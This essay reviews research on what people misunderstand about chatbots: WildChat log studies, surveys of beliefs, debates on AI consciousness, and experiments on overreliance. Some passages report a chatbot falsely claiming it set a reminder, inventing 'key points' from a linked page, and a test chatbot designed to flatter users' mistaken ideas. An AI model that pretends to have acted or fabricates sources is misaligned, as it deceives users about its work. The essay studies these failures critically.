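*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, by O'Brien and colleagues, analyzes existing conversations instead of questioning users. The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million that people had with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Its settings are public, and it could not browse the web, run programs, produce images or remember earlier conversations, so the researchers knew that anyone who asked it to open a web page was asking for something impossible.

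A pilot study showed how hard it is to infer users' beliefs from their requests. Two researchers checked 500 randomly chosen conversations about Python programming against a list of 11 possible misconceptions and found likely cases in 50. Three others then coded 29 of those 50. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. By convention that is "moderate" agreement, but it is too weak to support a count of the misconceptions.

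Coders disagreed partly because they could easily miss the one sentence that mattered in a long transcript, and partly because the original coders flagged anything plausible while the new ones wanted clear cases. The hardest problem was the ambiguity of everyday language. A user who asks whether a program "works" may think the chatbot can run it, or may just want an opinion on the code. The researchers dropped three categories with this kind of problem and kept eight that are easier to identify in transcripts.

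For the main study, a language model read 11,429 English-language conversations containing Python code, once for each of the eight misconceptions, with instructions to flag doubtful cases too. A second model rechecked the flagged conversations, which left 957. Three researchers independently coded 30 of these, with an agreement of 0.62 (kappa). Agreement rose to 0.72 after they corrected two oversights and agreed that asking for an equation is different from asking for its solution.

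A third model then proposed labels for all the candidates. One researcher read every conversation and accepted or rejected each label, and three co-authors each rechecked 100 conversations. The co-authors agreed with the first reader almost every time, but they could see the existing labels, so this agreement is weaker evidence than the 0.72. After the researchers removed duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, 754 hand-checked conversations remained, and 450 of them contained a request for a capability the chatbot lacked.

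Web access was the most common, in 221 conversations, as when a user wrote "look at this website, it shows how to create lag in mlforecast". People used the chatbot as a calculator in 85 conversations, wanted it to run code in 84, and wanted a picture, a sound or other non-text output in 62. The other four categories, such as remembering an earlier conversation, each had eight cases or fewer.

The 450 conversations are about 4% of those screened, but that isn't an estimate of how many users were mistaken. The screening may have missed cases, many of the chatbot's users probably worked in IT, and the researchers looked only at conversations containing Python.

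### Why a request is not a belief

Some people make requests just to try things out, and others make them without thinking about the chatbot at all. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that 79 of the 450 conversations contained pasted school or university assignments. A student who pastes in a whole worksheet, including an instruction to attach a screenshot, may not have formed any view of what the chatbot can do.

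The calculator category seems to be the weakest evidence of misunderstanding. It includes questions such as "what is 9+10", which a language model will answer correctly without a calculator, so a user who expects an answer need not be mistaken. The evidence is better when users object to the chatbot's response. One person who asked for a graph and got code replied, "no, I mean, directly draw a plot in this chat window", and almost certainly thought the chatbot could do it.

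Logs also miss beliefs that don't change what people type. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will ask for the capital of Peru in the same words as someone who knows it doesn't. The users in all 11,429 conversations could hold the most common misconception in the American survey, and the logs wouldn't show it.

### How the assistant replied

In the same logs, the researchers searched the chatbot's replies to these requests for first-person refusals, such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access", and found at least one in 138 of the 450 conversations (31%). The rate was 63% for pictures and other non-text output, 36% for running code, and about 25% for both web access and calculations. The search would have missed replies that only hinted that the chatbot couldn't do the task. But the true rates for everything except web access may be lower, because the researchers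 left out conversations in which the user was happy to get a program instead of a picture, a result or a number.

In other conversations, the chatbot added a caveat, offered a different kind of help, or attempted the task without mentioning its limits. Sometimes it pretended to have done what the user asked. It told one user, "I have set a reminder for you", although it had no way to set one. When another user gave it a link to a technical page, it listed "key points from the linked website" that described a different method from the one on the page.

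In a third case, the chatbot wrote code for a dataset it could not open and guessed the column names. When the code failed, it advised the user to check the data.

These replies affect the beliefs that researchers are trying to measure. A user who asks for a picture and gets none has some evidence that the chatbot can't make one, while a user who asks for a summary of a web page and gets a fluent but made-up one has apparent proof that the chatbot can read web pages. The pattern of repeat requests fits this explanation. The researchers treated each internet address as one user. Of the 144 addresses that made a web-access request, 26 did so in more than one conversation, while none of the 62 that asked for non-text output repeated the request in another conversation. The researchers note that people who were refused a picture may instead have stopped using the chatbot and so disappeared from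 the data.

Several of these requests would not be mistakes with current chatbots, but the method still works for any product whose features the researchers know. A company could apply it to its own logs.

### Does any instrument name the wrong belief?

Two people who score 8 out of 12 on AICOS-S may have missed entirely different questions. Topic scores would help show where each person's errors were, but the short test's six topic scores are too unreliable to use, and Verí recommends interpreting only the total. The full AICOS has somewhat better topic scores, with reliabilities between 0.60 and 0.73. Even a reliable low score on generative AI wouldn't distinguish a misconception from a knowledge gap.

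Individual answers contain more information than scores. One AICOS question, included in the short version, is about what a text recognition system can do after learning from example texts. One wrong option is that it recognizes only texts identical to the examples, which is close to the database belief. Another is that it can recognize any text, image or sound, which is a large overestimate. The usual scoring gives both answers zero, but anyone with people's answers to the short version could count how many chose each option.

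Most of the published questions would reveal little about what people believe when they answer wrongly. One asks which system is most likely to use AI: flight surveillance, satellite positioning, 3D printing or stock management. The official answer is stock management, but it's hard to say what a person who picks 3D printing believes. Markus and colleagues estimated that people with almost no knowledge would still answer the most easily guessed AICOS questions correctly about a third of the time. Blind guessing among four options would be right a quarter of the time, so some of the wrong options probably fool hardly anyone. Concept inventories are designed to avoid wrong options like these.

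The chat-log categories name specific beliefs, such as "this chatbot can open links", but they identify users only by anonymous internet addresses and capture a belief only when it happens to show up in a request. A teacher cannot yet use any of these instruments to find out whether a particular student thinks ChatGPT is a database, and how sure the student is. An instrument that could do this would need a question for each belief, with checks against guessing. Its developers would then need to watch the same people use a chatbot, to find out whether those who choose the database option check the chatbot's answers less often.

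## What do users get wrong about AI, and who decides the right answer?

National surveys show roughly how common the main beliefs about AI are, but not what any one person believes. The percentage of people who get a question wrong depends on an answer key that someone wrote. Some keys are out of date because many chatbots can now do things they couldn't do when researchers wrote the questions. On other questions, such as whether a chatbot has feelings, experts disagree about the answer.

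### How common are the beliefs?

The August 2025 survey by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research also included questions on what chatbots do and how AI systems learn to write. Mishra reports that 86% of the 2,301 US adults knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Only 39% chose the best answer on how AI systems learn to write, which was that they "read huge amounts of text from books, websites, and articles". A third thought programmers wrote down rules for how to write, and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions.

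On another question, about half (51%) knew that "hallucination" means the AI is making something up, while 21% thought it means the AI creates images in its mind and 18% thought it means too many questions have overwhelmed the AI. Mishra's conclusion that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up probably overstates the problem, because someone can catch a chatbot inventing a restaurant without knowing the term. In the same month, Pew Research Center found that about half of Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate.

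People who use chatbots did no better on the two questions closest to the Avianca case. Among regular users, 27% chose the next-words answer and 44% chose the database answer, almost the same as in the whole sample. On hallucination, 49% of users and 52% of non-users answered correctly, a difference that could easily be sampling error. Frequent users and college graduates did better on how AI learns. People may learn little from daily use about how chatbots produce answers, because a correct answer looks the same whether the chatbot found it or generated it.

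Technical training doesn't reliably remove the database belief either. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* put open questions to 63 final-year computer engineering students at a university in the United Arab Emirates in autumn 2025. Most attributed hallucinations to the way models generate text, but many described AI as a research engine that invents something when it can't find the answer in its "database". These students held the database belief and also knew about hallucinations. The American question could not record that combination because its four options were separate.

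Estimates of how accurate people think AI is vary with the wording of the question. In a February 2026 poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that 35% of Americans trusted AI a fair amount or a great deal, and 58% trusted it little or not at all. In a separate survey from 31 March to 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens more narrowly about trusting AI to "provide accurate information"; 47% had at least a fair amount of trust and 45% did not. Only 23% trusted AI to make ethical decisions, so a general question about trust probably mixes several opinions. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, from August 2025, found that 53% of people who had seen AI search summaries had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot. None of these answers can be right or wrong, because "a fair amount" of trust doesn't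 correspond to any error rate.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) has the best recent figures on memory and feelings. It reports a May 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes, a group that made up 27% of the adults screened. The table shows the percentage who strongly or somewhat agreed with each statement about AI, and the last row shows the percentage who trusted AI's information "completely" or "quite a lot".

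| Statement | All | Low use | High use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from its encounters with me | 75% | 57% | 87% |
| Has the capacity to think and reason | 60% | 33% | 76% |
| Understands me as a person | 43% | 14% | 61% |
| Makes moral judgments about right and wrong | 42% | 18% | 58% |
| Cares about my well-being | 36% | 12% | 53% |
| Trust in AI's information and advice | 47% | 11% | 66% |

These percentages don't represent the whole population, which includes many people who never talk to a chatbot about their feelings. Since 36% of 27% is about 10%, roughly one in ten American internet users both turn to AI for emotional or social purposes and agree that it cares about them. That is a minimum for the share of all American internet users who agree. Some respondents may also have agreed out of habit, which would raise the figures, because every statement was favorable. On the statement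 about caring, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed.

Nearly all of these figures are American. One survey is mostly European, but it has a small sample of volunteers, so it is more useful for comparing groups than for estimating how common a belief is.

### When the right answer is only part of the story

The Searchlight survey's correct answer to the database question was that a chatbot guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned. Lin accepts this as a description of the mechanism, but lists the idea that language models are "just autocomplete" as the first of six misconceptions. Lin's example of what this idea misses is GeneGPT, a language model that still predicts the next token but can also look up genes in online databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

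Lin's taxonomy rests on four distinctions:

- **Training and the deployed system.** A model first learns to predict text, but the product that people use has been through further training and may have search, tools and filters around it.
- **Distribution and sample.** The model learns probabilities for many possible continuations, and any one reply is a single draw from them. Settings such as temperature affect which draw comes out.
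- **Three kinds of memory.** Information can be in the weights, in the context or in external storage.
- **Competence and agency.** A system can do a task well without having beliefs, wishes or experiences.

Each of the six misconceptions starts from something true and then ignores at least one of these distinctions.

| Misconception | What is true in it | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are just autocomplete | They learn first by predicting the next token | Later training and tools change what the system can do |
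| They give the average of the internet | They learn from a very large body of text | They also learn rare patterns, and bland replies mostly come from product settings |
| They just memorize their training data | They reproduce some passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| They remember everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use, but a product may store information separately | It treats weights, context and storage as one memory |
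| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Safety training changes the same weights that hold knowledge and skills |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | It treats skill as proof of a mind, or the lack of a human-like mind as proof of no understanding |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 illustrates the fifth. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Part of the censorship is also in the model's weights, and outside groups had to train the model further or edit its weights to reduce it. Someone who believed that the censorship was only a filter would wrongly expect the model to answer freely once the filter was gone.

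The fourth misconception bears on Rainie and Husser's most popular statement, that AI "learns from its encounters with me". A model doesn't learn during a chat, but a product with stored memory does in the everyday sense, and a future model may too if the company trains it on saved conversations. So it would be wrong to count the 75% who agreed as mistaken. Researchers could find out what they meant by asking whether the chatbot will know next week what they told it today, and then checking the product's memory settings.

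The Searchlight question about learning has a milder version of the same problem. The 23% who thought that people typed in answers were partly right, because later training does use human-written example answers, though "millions of questions" may be an exaggeration. The belief that programmers wrote the rules of writing is much less accurate.

Expert organizations also give answers that another expert would mark wrong. The Association for Psychological Science warns authors that language models can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin groups this warning with the autocomplete misconception, because scientific plausibility depends on the prompt, the tools and whether someone checked the content against the sources. Lin similarly objects to publishers' statements that AI cannot replicate human creative thinking, because that depends on the creative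 task.

The European survey, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), also asked about creativity. It compared 212 members of the public with 76 people who research or develop AI, recruited in 2025 through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site. (This is Chenghua Lin, not the Zhicheng Lin of the taxonomy.) Of the public, 74% strongly believed that AI cannot be creative, compared with 32% of the practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that the practitioners may define creativity differently, counting new combinations of existing ideas as creative. If so, scoring the public's answer as wrong would penalize people for how they define the word.

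### Chatbots that do look things up

*Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) is a classroom study in which students explained why language models sometimes produce incorrect or nonsensical text. The researchers counted the explanation that the model "searches the web" as a misconception. They were right about a language model on its own, but ChatGPT has search available by default, so a student thinking of ChatGPT could fairly say that it searches the web for some answers and that errors on web pages cause some of its mistakes.

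Many people now encounter AI mainly through search. In February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026).

The Searchlight option that a chatbot looks up "the exact answer in a database" is wrong even for chatbots with search, which still write their own replies. But a respondent who has seen a chatbot search and cite its sources would reasonably choose this option over the one about guessing words, since no other option mentions finding information. Some people who chose it may therefore have had a roughly accurate picture, and the survey can't separate them from those who imagine a store of finished answers.

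A better version would name the product and split the question into three. Does this chatbot search the web for every answer, some answers, or none? When it searches, does it copy the answer or write its own? Can it cite a real page and still be wrong about what the page says? The answer to the first question will change as products change, so researchers would need to check it on the day of the survey. The answers to the other two should last longer. The question that would have mattered most to Schwartz is whether ChatGPT can cite a court case that doesn't exist, and that question doesn't depend on how people picture the mechanism.

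### How often is a chatbot wrong?

The correct answer to this question varies even more between products. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and records whether they decline to answer or guess when they don't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum-effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. Two Google models had much lower rates, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

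Artificial Analysis calls this figure the hallucination rate, but it isn't the share of a model's answers that are false. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, gives false answers to 59% of the other 20, and declines to answer the rest. About 12 of its 100 replies are false, which is 12% of all replies, or 13% if we exclude the questions it declined. A survey respondent who thinks that about one answer in eight is false would be right about this model, but a researcher who compared that estimate with the published 59% would wrongly record a serious misconception.

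A second model might answer only 50 questions correctly and guess on 11% of the rest. It would give five or six false answers, fewer than the first model, but also 30 fewer correct ones. Which model is more accurate depends on whether declining to answer counts as a failure, so a survey question about accuracy has to specify how declined questions are counted too.

Search and other tools also change the figure. Lin cites a result in which adding retrieved information to the prompt improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 32.6% to 49% on FreshQA, a test of factual questions. A survey about "AI" in general doesn't specify any of this. In Pew Research Center's *Chatbots are most commonly top of mind when Americans think of AI* (2026), 8% of adults thought first of robots and science fiction, and 7% of images and videos, so some people who report distrusting "AI" may not have a chatbot in mind.

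Researchers can score beliefs about accuracy fairly if they fix the model, its settings and the task:

misjudgement = perceived accuracy − actual accuracy

Researchers would show respondents a few sample questions and ask how many out of 100 answers from a named model will be right. They would then run the full set of questions through the same model, with the same settings, and count the right answers. If 87 out of 100 are right, someone who said 95 has overestimated the model by 8 points, and someone who said 60 has underestimated it by 27.

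Those two people's errors average −9.5, which suggests that the public trusts the model too little, even though one of the two trusts it too much. Researchers should therefore also report how many people overestimate by more than some margin, such as 10 points. Unsure people tend to estimate near the middle, which will also distort the scores. This score won't detect when someone is exactly right about the overall rate but trusts the wrong answers.

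YouGov's spring survey had people compare AI with professionals on particular tasks. For translating languages, 47% thought AI was better and 19% thought it was worse. For diagnosing medical conditions, 22% thought AI was better and 38% thought it was worse.

Some of that 38% may be underestimating AI. Lin cites a 2024 randomized trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors using conventional resources. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the trial used written cases, so it doesn't show whether a respondent who imagined a doctor examining a frightened patient was wrong. To mark answers right or wrong, YouGov would have to specify the task and whether it was comparing doctors with AI alone or with doctors using AI.

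### Is it a mistake to think that a chatbot is conscious?

Researchers can check users' beliefs about an AI's accuracy by testing it, but no such test exists for consciousness. Estimates of how many people believe AI is conscious also vary a lot. *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) surveyed 300 US residents about ChatGPT and found that about two-thirds attributed some degree of conscious experience to it. The University of Waterloo publicized the study under a headline that said, in effect, that most people think AI is conscious.

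That headline overstates the data. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, a later study from the same group, describes a scale on which 1 means ChatGPT "clearly does not have conscious experiences" and 100 means it clearly has them. The two-thirds in the first study are everyone who chose a rating above the lowest on such a scale, including people who would choose 5 because they are fairly sure, but not certain, that ChatGPT isn't conscious.

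A yes-or-no question produces a much smaller figure. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) cites a survey of 3,500 Americans, conducted between 2021 and 2023, in which 20% believed current AI systems were sentient. That question was about AI in general rather than ChatGPT, so the yes-or-no format may not explain the whole gap.

Some researchers treat the belief as an error. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* discusses these findings as "over-attribution", arguing that language models have no body, no feelings to ground their words and no known physical basis for experience. Lin's taxonomy also states that language models lack subjective experience, and it treats claims about their emotions as variants of the sixth misconception.

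Other experts are less sure. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) describes a team of neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers who compared AI systems with six scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among current systems, but thought future ones could qualify. It also discusses two philosophers, Goldstein and Schwitzgebel, who argue that if one of the leading theories is right, some AI agents built on language models may already be conscious.

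Global workspace theory holds that the brain makes a piece of information conscious by broadcasting it widely, so that memory, speech and decision-making can all use it. Its leading advocate is the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) commented on research by Gurnee and colleagues, who found something similar in the middle layers of a language model, a set of internal states whose contents the model can report. Dehaene and Naccache see several close parallels with the human workspace, but also important differences, including in the machine's anatomy and its sense of self. Their commentary doesn't settle whether a system with this structure would feel anything, and someone who rejects the theory has no reason to accept the structure as evidence that it does.

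*AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 book by Schwitzgebel, argues that neither experts nor the public know whether AI is conscious, and that society won't find out. It accepts that near-term AI consciousness might be impossible, but denies that this is obvious.

AI companies are divided too. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter morally, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026). It has also banned extreme and needless cruelty towards them. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026) reports that he called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This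 argument is about the consequences of a policy, and it would be just as strong if the models were conscious. Both companies sell chatbots, so neither is neutral.

Given this disagreement, a survey that marks "ChatGPT might be conscious" as wrong assumes Suleyman is right, and one that marks a flat denial as wrong assumes Schwitzgebel is. *AI models as consciousness attributors* separates the question of whether a system is conscious from the question of whether and why people think it is. Surveys can answer the second question, and can report how many people lean towards yes, are unsure or rule it out without calling any of these groups mistaken.

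Some related beliefs do have right answers, such as beliefs about expert opinion. "Scientists agree that ChatGPT is conscious" is false, and so is "Scientists agree that no AI could ever be conscious", whatever the truth about AI consciousness.

Users can also misunderstand why chatbots talk as they do. Lin notes that chat interfaces and later training encourage first-person replies that sound socially reassuring. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression in a chatbot's replies affected perceived consciousness more than apparent knowledge did, though the same cue made some respondents more inclined to see consciousness and others less. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is conscious because it wrote that it was sad has a poor reason, even if the conclusion is true. Researchers can therefore ask in a survey whether training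 affects what a chatbot writes about its feelings, and mark "no" as wrong.

The statement that AI "cares about my well-being" needs splitting in the same way. People dispute whether any feeling lies behind a kind reply, but a researcher can check whether a particular chatbot is designed to contact someone if the user is in danger, or to bring up an illness the user mentioned last month. The 36% who agreed with Rainie and Husser's statement probably include people who would correctly answer those questions about the chatbot's design and people who would be badly wrong about what it would do for them in an emergency.

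## Does believing that AI is rarely wrong lead to harm?

Evidence is mixed on whether believing that AI is rarely wrong leads to harm. Someone who thinks a chatbot is almost never wrong has little reason to check its answers, and people who trust AI more do accept more of its mistakes. But haste, effort and the chatbot's manner also affect what people accept, and it is hard to trace a wrong answer to a harm such as a missed deadline or an untreated illness.

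### Two error rates

Overreliance and underreliance can each be expressed as a rate:

overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

underreliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 12 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects 8 of the 80 right ones. Then the user reads about AI inventing court cases and grows suspicious of everything the chatbot writes. The table assumes that a user who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one, and that a user who rejects a right answer ends up with a wrong one.

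| User | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | Mistakes in 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news story | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 20 |
| After the news story | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 38 |

The user now trusts AI less and makes almost twice as many mistakes. With a chatbot that was right only half the time, the user would make 35 mistakes at either level of trust, and with a worse one, trusting it less would reduce mistakes. So a survey that finds trust in AI has fallen can't show that people rely on it better. To improve with this chatbot, the user would have to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly "appropriate reliance".

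A person may also agree with a wrong answer because they already had it in mind. To exclude such cases, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looked only at decisions where a person's first choice differed from the AI's, and calculated how often people switched when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

People who start with the right answer seem hard to mislead. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, teams that were right at first switched to a wrong answer only 1.7% of the time. The rate rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

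### How accurate do people think the answers are?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), 301 people in the US read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions, with explanations. For each of 40 questions, participants estimated the probability that the model's answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions, they often gave high probabilities to wrong answers.

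The models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions, partly because the researchers chose questions across the full range of the models' confidence, which gave extra weight to hard ones. Participants couldn't have known this, so some of the overestimate may have been a reasonable guess about how the models usually perform.

That excuse doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, participants rated the right answer higher only about 59% to 60% of the time, when chance would be 50%. Using the models' internal probabilities, the figure was 75% to 78%, so the explanations did not convey information that the models had. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that people followed an AI's predictions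 more often when given an explanation, and that much of the increase was on wrong predictions.

Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answers, and 82% of these matched the model's. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

Steyvers and colleagues then picked out the responses where the wording of the explanation, such as "I am not sure", matched the model's internal confidence. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in these responses, but their own answers were no more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but didn't know enough to replace it. Knowing how likely an answer is to be right only helps someone who has another way to find the answer.

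### Do people who trust AI accept more of its mistakes?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot they could consult, which the researchers had secretly made wrong on some puzzles. In the first of three experiments, people who opened the chat followed incorrect advice about 80% of the time (the overreliance rate) and rejected correct advice less than 10% of the time (the underreliance rate), according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Participants got 71% of puzzles right when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong, compared with about 46% for people working alone.

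People with an overreliance rate of 80% can still benefit from the chatbot. If their behavior doesn't change with its overall accuracy, they will do better with it than without it once it is right on more than about 38% of puzzles, since 0.38 × 71 + 0.62 × 31 is about 46. This calculation counts every mistake equally, but in a court filing, one invented case can do more harm than many correct ones do good.

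Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the faulty advice, which supports the idea that the belief matters. But Shaw and Nave also found that people who scored lower on reasoning ability, and people who enjoy effortful thinking less, were more likely to follow it. Trust may therefore partly reflect how much effort a person puts into a puzzle.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) directly observed whether people check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil, and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones, and could look anything up. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

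Whether people checked an answer depended more on what they already thought of chatbots than on the answer itself. Some always checked, including people who wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot, and others never did. Checking on the web did not predict higher accuracy, but consulting a second AI system did. Participants earned £0.10 for each question they answered, right or wrong, so they earned nothing extra for checking.

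Low opinions of AI can cause errors too. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to spot deception with help from an AI's judgments. Those who thought the average person was better at this than the AI departed further from its judgments, but the correlation was weak (0.18, or about 3% shared variation).

These measures of trust don't quite measure the belief that AI is rarely wrong. The questionnaire in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes closer because it includes a question about how often the adviser was incorrect. But participants could only answer it after receiving the advice. Someone who had accepted a wrong answer would naturally report few errors, so a low estimate could be a result of overreliance instead of its cause.

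Someone can also be right about a system's usual accuracy and still be misled when it fails. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an assistant that helped people answer questions about videos. In the third round, the researchers switched some participants, without telling them, to an assistant that gave wrong answers. Among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy fell to around 20%, while reported confidence stayed fairly stable. Those people had good reason to think the assistant was accurate, because it had been accurate until then.

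Users may not notice when one chatbot is worse than another. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students tried to fix faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one designed to agree with their mistaken ideas and one designed to correct them. The students did worse with the agreeable chatbot and relied on its bad advice more often. Yet they rated both as equally reliable, and 71% reported noticing no difference. Perceived accuracy therefore can't explain why they behaved differently with the two. Yazan and colleagues similarly found that people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral.

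### Why people who know less about AI are keener to use it

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across seven studies that people who knew less about AI were generally keener to use it but rated it as less capable. This is the opposite of what we would expect if overestimating AI drove people to use it.

In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text as written). Each additional correct answer went with a rating 0.05 points lower, or half a point for ten answers. In another study of 401 people, those who scored lower on a different test reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

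In the 1,000-person study that measured perceived capability, participants with lower scores saw AI as less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity, but they were also more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe at it. Tully and colleagues conclude that this sense of magic explains the link between lower scores and wanting to use AI. The link became stronger when they held perceived capability and fear constant.

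The correlations between knowledge and enthusiasm, calculated from the published statistics, are modest, at about −0.23 for the students, −0.28 for past use and −0.07 in the study of capability. The researchers measured the sense of magic but did not vary it, so it may accompany enthusiasm for AI without causing it.

The task also matters. In the last study, low scorers preferred AI more than high scorers did for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as humor or emotion, but this reversed for tasks that people associate with qualities machines share, such as logic. Finding a legal deadline is probably closer to the second group.

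These studies also didn't measure whether people accept AI's mistakes, which is different from wanting to use it. Still, teaching people how often AI errs may do little to discourage enthusiasts who already doubt its abilities.

### Knowing that AI errs and not checking

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question. They chose a chatbot that got these questions wrong almost every time. In the first of five experiments, people without the chatbot declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In the third, average confidence was 30 without the chatbot and 76 with it, while 28% of answers were correct without it and 10% with it.

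These people seem to have believed what they read. But in the third experiment, some participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Among participants with access to the chatbot, those with money at stake consulted it on 4.9 of the six questions and got 17% right, compared with 5.4 questions and 10% for those without. The payments gave them no new information about the chatbot's accuracy, so some of them must have had doubts that they would have ignored with nothing at stake. They still did much worse than people who had the same stakes and no chatbot, who got 33% right. Lack of effort explains part of the overreliance, but most of it remained when people were paid a small amount for right answers.

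Skipping a check can be sensible. If checking always reveals the right answer, it is worth doing when:

chance that the answer is wrong × cost of a wrong answer > cost of checking

Suppose 14% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and checking one takes two minutes. If a wrong answer would waste ten minutes, the expected loss from not checking is 1.4 minutes, so a user who knows the error rate won't check. If it would waste an hour, the expected loss is 8.4 minutes, so that user should check. A user who thinks only 2% of answers are wrong would expect to lose 1.2 minutes from the hour-long mistake and would skip the check. The misconception changes behaviour only in the second case, where the stakes are high enough to justify checking but too low for someone who thinks errors are rare to check.

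The formula also helps explain why people who know about hallucinations still fail to catch them. The lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that did not exist almost certainly knew that AI makes mistakes. He may have thought the risk was small for that document, or he may have been in a hurry.

### From a wrong answer to real damage

Law has the clearest record of harm because courts describe what happened. Schwartz's mistaken idea of ChatGPT led to sanctions, and Aarons paid a $5,000 fine for invented testimony. But court cases leave out lawyers who held the same beliefs and checked anyway, so they can't show how much those beliefs raised the risk.

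The evidence about voting starts with AI's wrong answers rather than users' beliefs. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, researchers asked seven AI products common voter questions on behalf of an American nonprofit. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated on a stated fact. They judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day.

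In a nonprofit's test, Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic responded that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version.

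Other tests used different standards. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated, though an incomplete answer can still be true. The Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides, and one of ChatGPT's guides included a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*).

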